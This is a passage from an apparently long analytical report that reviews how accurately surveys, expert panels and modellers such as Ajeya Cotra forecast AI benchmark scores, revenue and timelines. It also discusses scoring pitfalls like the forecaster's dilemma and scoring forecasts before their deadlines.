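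On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from a figure that was too high. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7%, and these respondents based their forecasts on that number. But o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem, and the question counted only single-attempt scores, for which the record in December 2024 was 62%. Respondents' forecasts erred in the same direction as the starting figure, whether it was too low or too high. An assessor who finds that a survey's errors run in one direction should therefore check its information sheet before drawing conclusions about the respondents.

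Epoch AI gives other reasons for the Cybench error. Many respondents based their forecasts on how hard the problems looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

#### One announcement, two opposite errors

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement on 20 December was about 30 points too low, while the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. If the survey had closed before the announcement, it would have been another example of forecasters expecting too little progress in mathematics.

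The later group had good reason to raise its forecasts, since o3's reported score of 24% had already passed what the earlier group expected for the end of 2025. But OpenAI had measured that score itself. Epoch AI, whose tests were used to resolve the question, measured at most 18.7% for o3. The FrontierMath forecasts may therefore have been too high partly because they started from a score that was too high.

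The choice of forecasters matters as much as the date. In August 2025, eight months after the survey, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most members of the panel he had joined. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel's forecasts for 2026 were therefore far too low on a benchmark that AI Digest's respondents had predicted almost exactly for 2025. The respondents' good results do not show that forecasters in general had learned from the errors of 2022, because the respondents were different people who expected human-level AI much sooner.

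#### Uncertain results

Several of the results are uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result were not for quite the same test. The RE-Bench score comes from five of the seven tasks and from a model that may not have been the best available.

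AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's table lists all three increases as having happened, so the three errors run in the same direction, as they must when every event happens. If the questions were independent, the chance of all three happening would be 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30, or about 12%. The result on weapons is doubtful, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to declare that question unanswerable. Without that question, the chance of both remaining increases was 39%, again assuming independence. A fourth question, on persuasion, was dropped when OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

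Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters. For revenue, only 58% did. These percentages do not test calibration in the usual sense, because all the intervals for a question are scored against the same outcome. If revenue had grown a little less, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the result.

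AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, naively, the world is roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, because the survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. The survey data give little support for that inference. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores imply about when human-level AI will arrive. Respondents who expected it by 2030 scored no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse.

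### How the choice of questions creates a lean

Selective reporting of the AI Digest survey results could support opposite conclusions, even if every number were accurate. A report that covered only Cybench and revenue would show that even enthusiasts underestimate AI, while one that covered only SWE-bench Verified and public concern would show that they exaggerate.

Organisers can introduce the same problem through their choice of benchmarks. They tend to pick the ones AI companies are working hard to beat, because those are more interesting, and progress on them is likely to be faster than on less popular tests. Steinhardt's first contest included two vision benchmarks, on which the crowd's forecasts were nearly right or slightly too high. His second review covered only MATH and MMLU, which he called the most notable. That was reasonable for studying language models, but a count of Hypermind's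 misses over the two years therefore includes a larger share of fast-moving benchmarks than the original design did.

Questions about dates can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look biased if they are scored too early. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty achievements a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If she is perfectly calibrated, about five will have happened by the end of 2026, all of them years before her median date. The other fifteen have no date yet, so a table of errors leaves them out. It will show five early arrivals out of five, even though she was right that a quarter of the achievements would happen by then.

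### The forecaster's dilemma

People also choose which forecasts to examine after they know the results, and they usually choose those whose results were surprising. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) shows that this makes even an ideal forecaster look biased.

For example, suppose a forecaster predicts how many points the record will rise on each of 100 benchmarks. She correctly expects an average gain of 10 points on half of them and 20 on the other half. Each actual gain is 10 points above or below her forecast with equal probability, and nobody can predict which. A rival, the alarmist, has the same information but adds 10 points to every forecast.

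| Her forecast | Actual gain | Number of benchmarks | Her error | Alarmist's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25 | −10 | −20 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 | +10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 25 | −10 | −20 |
| 20 | 30 | 25 | +10 | 0 |

Over all 100 benchmarks, the forecaster's average error is zero and her mean squared error is 100, while the alarmist's mean squared error is 200. Suppose a journalist looks only at the 25 benchmarks that rose by 30 points, because those made the news. The forecaster's predictions were too low on all 25, and the alarmist's were exactly right. The journalist will conclude that the forecaster always underestimates progress and that the alarmist predicted it correctly.

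Lerch and colleagues compared an ideal forecast with one that had a large upward bias, using 10,000 simulated cases drawn from bell curves. Over all cases, the ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the biased one had 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 for the ideal forecast and 1.61 for the biased one.

The size of the illusion depends on how predictable the outcomes are. Let y be how far an outcome lies above the long-run average, and let s be the share of the variance in outcomes that the best possible forecaster can foresee. In the bell-curve case,

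average ideal forecast, among cases with outcome y = s × y.

In the simulation, s was one third. When an outcome was 2 units above average, the ideal forecast had been, on average, only 0.67 units above average, so it looked 1.33 units too low. If s were 0.95, the ideal forecast would have averaged 1.9 units above, and the illusion would shrink to 0.1. Nobody knows the value of s for AI benchmarks, but it is probably not close to 1, because one paper can raise a record from 7% to 50% in a day.

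The remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. In the table above, benchmarks with a forecast of 10 rose by 10 on average, and those with a forecast of 20 rose by 20, so the bias disappears. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an example from supermarket sales. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, since no one predicts negative sales. A manager who checks only the unsold products will therefore always find that the forecasts were too high.

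Someone who cares mainly about extreme outcomes can give them more weight by asking for the probability that a benchmark score will pass some high threshold, then calculating the Brier score over all the benchmarks, including those that stayed below it. Lerch and colleagues show that instead multiplying each score by a weight that depends on the result makes a proper scoring rule improper, so forecasters gain by exaggerating. A fuller version of the threshold method adds up the Brier scores over every threshold of interest. In the simulation, with thresholds in the top 5% of the range, this version gave the ideal forecast 0.018 and the biased one 0.575, so it again ranked the ideal forecast ahead. It hardly separated the ideal forecast from one that ignored all current information, which scored 0.019, because extreme outcomes are rare and provide little evidence for telling forecasts apart,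 even under a good rule.

Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* recommends that platforms commit to a framework for comparing records in advance, which also removes the temptation to choose the questions afterwards. The 2022 Hypermind result is sound evidence by that standard, because Steinhardt fixed the four benchmarks and the date before anyone knew the scores, and he reported all four results. The forecaster's dilemma cannot explain why two of the four fell outside the 90% intervals. It does apply when people later cite the MATH forecast alone, because they have picked the most extreme of the four outcomes.

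## Expert panels and surveys that expected slower AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest that was much broader than Steinhardt's and also had questions fixed in advance. The contest ran from June to October and rewarded its 169 participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. This is the tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

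### AI forecasts too low, climate forecasts too high

Besides the Olympiad, participants predicted scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
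| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these figures are presumably the probability that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the QuALITY result fell at about the experts' 56th percentile, the MATH result at their 79th, and the MMLU result at their 75th. Calibrated forecasters often see results in that range, so only the Olympiad result was a real surprise to the experts. For the superforecasters, the three benchmark results fell between the 80th and 93rd percentiles.

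How strongly the four results favour the experts depends on how closely the questions were linked. If the questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give the whole set of outcomes a chance of about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', a ratio of 65. If the pace of improvement in language models settled all four questions, the chance of the whole set would be the lowest figure in each column, and the ratio would be 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. The true ratio is probably closer to 3.7 than to 65.

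Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture CO₂ directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI are therefore weak evidence that they understood AI better. Specialists may simply expect more from the technologies they study, and AI happened to advance quickly.

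The superforecasters' errors went in both directions, so general pessimism about technology can't explain them. The errors look more like those of people who expect moderate progress everywhere and can't tell which technologies will advance quickly. This pattern doesn't necessarily mean they forecast badly, because even an ideal forecaster will be too low on the biggest successes and too high on the biggest disappointments, as the forecaster's dilemma shows.

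Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat the simple baselines, but taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

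The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers, such as human extinction by 2100, deserve more trust. But the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This gives no reason to defer to either the worried or the unworried, but the test was not strong. The questions covered several fields, so a participant who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen could get the same score as one with the opposite record, even if the two disagreed completely about AI risk.

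### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel about AI every month. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has written the best overview of the results so far. He scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026, and his scores and the institute's own figures together show that most of the errors ran in the same direction.

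| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | at least 33%, around the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
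| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that between 20 November and 20 December 2025, a panel forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, the score that the median expert had expected AI to reach five years later.

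The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a comment under the institute's post, the hard set had 15 problems, and each of the four best models had solved only one when the panel received the question. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. A system that solves five out of 15 could have a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. Todd gives 53% as the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, which may differ because the site keeps changing its problems. The forecast was too low by either figure, but the exact size of the error is unknown.

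#### A miss that may have the wrong sign

The forecast for AI-assisted work also looks too low, but the organisers' starting figure complicates the error, as it did in the AI Digest survey. They told the panel that AI assisted 2% of US work hours, a number from an early version of a research paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. Someone who saw 2% and forecast 4% expected the share to double. Doubling the corrected figure gives

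2 × 4.1% = 8.2%,

which is well above the actual 5.7%. If the panellists reasoned this way, they expected too much growth, not too little. The range for the starting figure is so wide that the sign of the error remains uncertain, and an assessor should leave this question out of any count of misses.

#### Time horizons and an expected slowdown

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists predicted the longest task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, starting from a record of 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

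Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. That almost exactly matches the doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, though METR measured it at 50% reliability. The panel therefore forecast roughly what a simple trend would have given. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so nearly all the growth expected for the rest of the year had already happened.

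The experts' longer-range forecast was more cautious, with a median date of 2030 for a horizon of 8 hours. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, which is the same growth they expected within eight months of 2026, but here they allowed three to four years for it. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, but these two are hard to reconcile unless the experts expected a sharp slowdown, like the one in the International Energy Agency's solar projections.

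The superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, although in 2022 they had expected slower progress than the experts. Panellists also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which a "technology of the century" is one level above a "technology of the decade". Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20.

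#### The median and the people behind it

A panel's median can hide a great deal of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's forecasts.

Each part accounts for about half of the total variance, so the standard deviation of the pooled forecast is √2, or about 1.4, times that of a typical panellist. If all the distributions are bell curves, a result two of a typical panellist's standard deviations above the panel's centre would be at the 98th percentile for that panellist but only at the 92nd for the pooled forecast. The panel as a whole can therefore look reasonably calibrated while most of its members are overconfident.

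#### Todd's own forecasts

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but his errors were still mostly in the same direction. Outcomes fell within his stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts. The other two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He forecast a time horizon of about 6 hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October.

His main explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but he applied it to several questions at once, so his misses are close to a single error about the trend. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for this late in 2025.

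Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. He agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and that forecast was correct. So the errors run in one direction mainly for capabilities and revenue.

### One miss in three units

Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September. The simplest measure of this error is the difference, 94 − 32 = +62 percentage points.

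The second measure uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that served to compare the SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld errors:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The score he forecast, 32%, has log-odds of −0.75, and the actual score, 94%, has log-odds of 2.75. The error is therefore +3.5, which means the actual odds were 33 times the odds he forecast.

The third measure is how many years early the score arrived. This requires forecasts for more than one date, and Todd had also predicted 97% for 2030. If we take that to mean the end of 2030 and join his two forecasts with a straight line in log-odds, his forecast reaches 94% in the spring of 2030. The score came about three and a half years before that, or about four years before if the line is straight in percentage points instead.

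These measures can rank the same misses differently. The table below compares Todd's miss with the median expert's on LiveCodeBench Pro, using the institute's result of 33%.

| Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% | +62 | +3.5 | about 3.5 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), median expert: 14% in 2026 | 33% | +19 | +1.1 | about 5 |

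Todd's error is about three times as large as the experts' in both points and log-odds, but the experts' error is larger in years. They had expected the score to rise by only 19 points in four years, so even a modest error in points amounted to the full four years. An error in years therefore depends partly on how much growth the forecaster expected after the target date. If a forecaster expects no growth, a small error in level can be an infinite error in years.

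Years are the most useful unit of forecast error for a government or company deciding when to be ready. Log-odds are usually fairer for comparing benchmarks at different stages, but small changes in score can shift them a lot near 0% or 100%. Raising a score from 94% to 97% doubles the odds, and a few faulty questions could account for the difference. On a test with 15 problems, going from one solved to two more than doubles them. An assessor should choose the unit before looking at the errors, or at least report more than one.

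### Scoring a forecast before its deadline

Todd published his scores on 24 October 2026, but many of the forecasts were for the end of December. A record score can't fall, so a forecast is certainly too low once the record passes it. But nobody can call a forecast too high in October just because the record is still below it, since the record may catch up by the deadline. A list of known misses made before the deadline can therefore contain only forecasts that expected too little progress.

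Suppose a forecaster predicts what ten record scores will be at the end of the year, and five end up above her forecasts and five below. By October, three of the five high results have already passed her forecasts. Anyone scoring her then will count three forecasts as too slow, none as too fast and seven as undecided. Anyone scoring her in January will count five as too slow and five as too fast.

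One example in the October scores is Todd's prediction that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he thinks may have been too optimistic. It will count as a miss only if revenue is still below that when the year ends. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic already counted as too low in July.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines distorts how many misses fall on each side, but it doesn't create large misses. The FrontierMath record, for example, can't fall back to 32% in the last weeks of 2026. The individual misses in Todd's article are therefore sound evidence, but the misses need to be recounted after the deadlines to test his broader conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI.

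A question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. The 2022 tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he says so next year, the superforecasters will be penalized heavily at once, but if he hasn't said so by 2030, they will get credit only then.

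An assessor who can't wait for the forecast's end date can compare the latest result with what the forecast implied for that day. For example, the panel's experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. At a steady rate of growth, it would have reached 1.6 hours on 8 May. The actual figure was 3.1 hours, about one doubling ahead of their path, though still below their forecast for December. A result of 1.5 hours in October would have shown slower progress than they expected. The method assumes smooth progress, so one new model can still make a forecaster look too slow for a few months.

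### Surveys of AI researchers

Tournaments attract people who like forecasting. The longest record of ordinary AI researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

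#### Why the 2016 survey looked right and the 2022 survey looked wrong

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the researchers' median dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. By his count, the 2016 respondents had predicted six milestones too late and six too early. Only one result fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been almost certain that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. He concluded that they had got the pace of progress "just right".

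As in the Metaculus tournament, errors in opposite directions balanced out. AI systems transcribed speech, wrote simple computer programs and answered open-ended questions earlier than the researchers had expected, but they had not succeeded at folding laundry or at several video games by the dates the researchers gave. If the survey had included more questions about language and fewer about games, the same researchers would have underestimated the pace of progress overall.

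The largest errors were also not yet visible in 2023. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal had been 2066. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, which makes that forecast about 40 years too late. An even split in 2023 could not show this error, because milestones expected far in the future count as undecided until they happen or their forecast dates pass.

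The 2022 respondents did much worse in Alexander's scoring. Nine milestones had arrived earlier than their median dates, and none had arrived on time or late. But he scored the forecasts within about a year of the survey, and the earliest median date was 2024. No milestone could yet have arrived late, so the one-sided result was partly due to the timing.

The timing doesn't explain why eight of the nine milestones arrived so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Three of the nine had already happened when AI Impacts sent out the survey. For example, an AI system called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median researcher put that milestone in 2027. These three are errors about what AI could already do, and some respondents may have assumed that the survey only asked about things that hadn't happened yet. Another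 five came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey ended. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years, but one product accounts for all five, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent misses.

Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of a date. If "hard but not impossible" always means about six years away, then a forecaster says 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Their forecast would move by six years between the two surveys, whereas a forecast of a fixed date would not move. The forecast for the median milestone moved by three years, halfway between. On this account, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky that their usual number of years matched the pace of progress.

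#### Revisions in opposite directions

Since 2022 the researchers have moved their main forecast earlier, the year by which they give machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the medians as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

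Their forecasts for mathematics moved later instead. The 2022 respondents expected AI to produce publishable theorems by 2037. A year later the median was 22 years away, or about 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In December 2024 the median was about 2054.

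The two 2024 medians are hard to reconcile. Machines that outperform people at every task would also outperform them at mathematics, so it seems odd that they would need another twelve years to solve a famous problem. Most respondents work on neither question and may never have compared the two answers.

The wording of a question also has a large effect on forecasts. When researchers gave a date for the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the 2024 median was 2098, a difference of 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys. Because wording can move the median this much, any error smaller than a few decades is hard to interpret.

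The sample may also have contributed to the slow forecasts. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey and received answers from about 10%. They think researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey found its names. These researchers are the most likely to know about results before the public does. The review of forecasting methods mentions a selection effect in the opposite direction, since people who choose to work in AI may be unusually optimistic about it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

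### What a median date leaves out

In September 2026 an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. The solution came about 28 years earlier than the median forecast of 2054.

That figure alone does not show how badly the researchers forecast. A median says that half of the probability lies before a date, but not how much of it lies in the first two years. Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 thought that a solution was equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it had not arrived already. A median of mid-2054 then implies

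1 − 0.5^(1.75/29.5) = 4%

for a solution by September 2026. Another forecaster might have the same median but a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, which gives only 0.3%. Both missed by 28 years, yet the first gave the event about fifteen times the probability. Their log scores for a solution by that date are 3.2 and 5.9.

Other forecasts show how much probability forecasters can give to an early date while expecting a later one. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, who also gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. Half of Murphy and colleagues' experts gave at least a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2040. The panel's figure for 2030 was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Todd gave 7% for the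 end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

One way to compare these forecasts is to convert each into the constant yearly chance that would produce it. The table assumes that the panel and Todd made their forecasts in the second half of 2025.

| Forecast | As stated | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | about 2% |
| Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 | about 3% |
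| Expert panel | 20% by 2030 | about 4% |
| Expert panel | 60% by 2040 | about 6% |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | 26.5% before 2030 | about 6% |

The yearly chances differ by a factor of less than three, although the stated forecasts seem to be decades apart. On this measure, none of the groups expected a solution by late 2026, and the researchers whose median was 2054 were only somewhat further off than the rest. The real differences may be larger, because many people expect the chance to rise as AI improves. That would lower the early figures, perhaps some more than others. The questions also differ. Metaculus requires an AI system to work independently and counts the date of journal publication, while the panel also accepts substantial assistance.

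The same forecasters can look good or bad depending on which deadline is scored. If the September solution counts under the panel's question, the panel's 60% forecast for 2040 earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but its 20% forecast for 2030 earns a poor 0.64. The experts also disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave less than 30%, which scores worse than 0.49, and another quarter gave more than 81%, which scores better than 0.04.

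Choosing a forecaster for one striking success has the same problem as choosing forecasts by their outcomes. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted such progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". A fair score for Schmidt would have to include his other forecasts too.

Most of the data needed to score the researchers' forecasts already exist. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents to the surveys up to 2023 gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. The value of the combined curve at September 2026 is a probability that can be scored. This value depends on the shape of the curves and the method of combining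 them, especially for dates earlier than any that respondents considered. For example, averaging everyone's probabilities preserves the views of a minority who thought the milestone was likely to be reached early, while taking the median can erase them.

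## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts from 2020 to 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are easier to assess in detail than the surveys of AI researchers, because survey respondents seldom explained how they arrived at their dates and probabilities. In 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, she published a model with all its inputs written down, and in later years she also forecast by direct judgement. She now works at METR.

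### The Biological Anchors model

Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI". She defined the term in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

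The model compares two quantities, both measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. In any given year,

affordable compute = spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar

required compute = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ gains in efficiency since 2020.

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when affordable compute reaches required compute.

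The requirement was the hardest part to estimate, since nobody had trained such a system. Cotra used the human brain as a guide and weighted six estimates, or "anchors", which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
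| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all six anchors being far too low.

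She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. FLOP per dollar, which she put at 10¹⁷ in 2020, would double every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until the gains ran out.

By 2040, spending has grown to about $180 billion and a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer can afford 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor still requires 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, 6.5 times as much, even though better algorithms have cut its requirement by a factor of 1,000, the most Cotra allowed for this anchor. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the gap closes in the mid-2040s even if spending grows slowly after 2040.

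Combining all the anchors gave a probability of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds.

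Her most important reason was that the AI she was forecasting no longer had to be as capable. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because the resulting systems could then speed up everything else. Such an AI would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so she gave more weight to short horizons. She also expected more investment in research than her trend lines had assumed, and she noted that scaling was still producing gains and that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.

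The last reason on her list was a plain correction. Her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2020 used an old chip, retail rental prices and low utilisation. Fixing these multiplied it by

2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4.

In the example above, that alone makes the medium-horizon anchor affordable in about 2040 instead of 2046, so an error in a starting level can matter as much as a change of mind about what AI needs to do.

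The rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the input with the largest error, but Cotra did not list it as a separate reason. A commenter had heard that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year, and asked whether she still expected it to double every 2.5 years.

Cotra acknowledged that she had a motive to update slowly, because a large change would make her earlier views look less reasonable. She also acknowledged pressure to move her dates earlier, since most of her friends expected AI soon and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late but almost never that they were too early.

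### Assumed and actual inputs

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score Cotra's forecast of when it will. People who call her 2050 date wrong are comparing it with newer forecasts. In 2022 she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2026, which is the first of her probabilities to come due. If it doesn't arrive by then, that forecast will have a Brier score of only 0.01. The inputs to her forecasts can already be scored, because several years of data now exist for them.

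Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates by Epoch AI. It draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, *Takeoff Speeds Update*, which rescored Tom Davidson's economist-style successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and originally forecast full automation of the economy around 2040.

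| Input | Cotra's assumption | Assumed yearly factor | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $20 million at the end of 2020, $1 billion by 2025 | about 2.2 | about 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | doubles every 2 to 3.5 years | about 1.3 | about 3 |
| All three multiplied | | about 3.7 | 10 to 12 |

Alexander gives similar totals, 3.6 expected and 10.7 actual. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between them.

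Cotra's forecast of training spending was close, though the level may have been too high. A reply under *Takeoff Speeds Update* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released early in 2025, cost $400 million to train. Spending apparently started lower than she assumed but grew a little faster. Her growth rate for the years after 2025, a factor of 1.4 a year, looks much too low if the recent trend continues.

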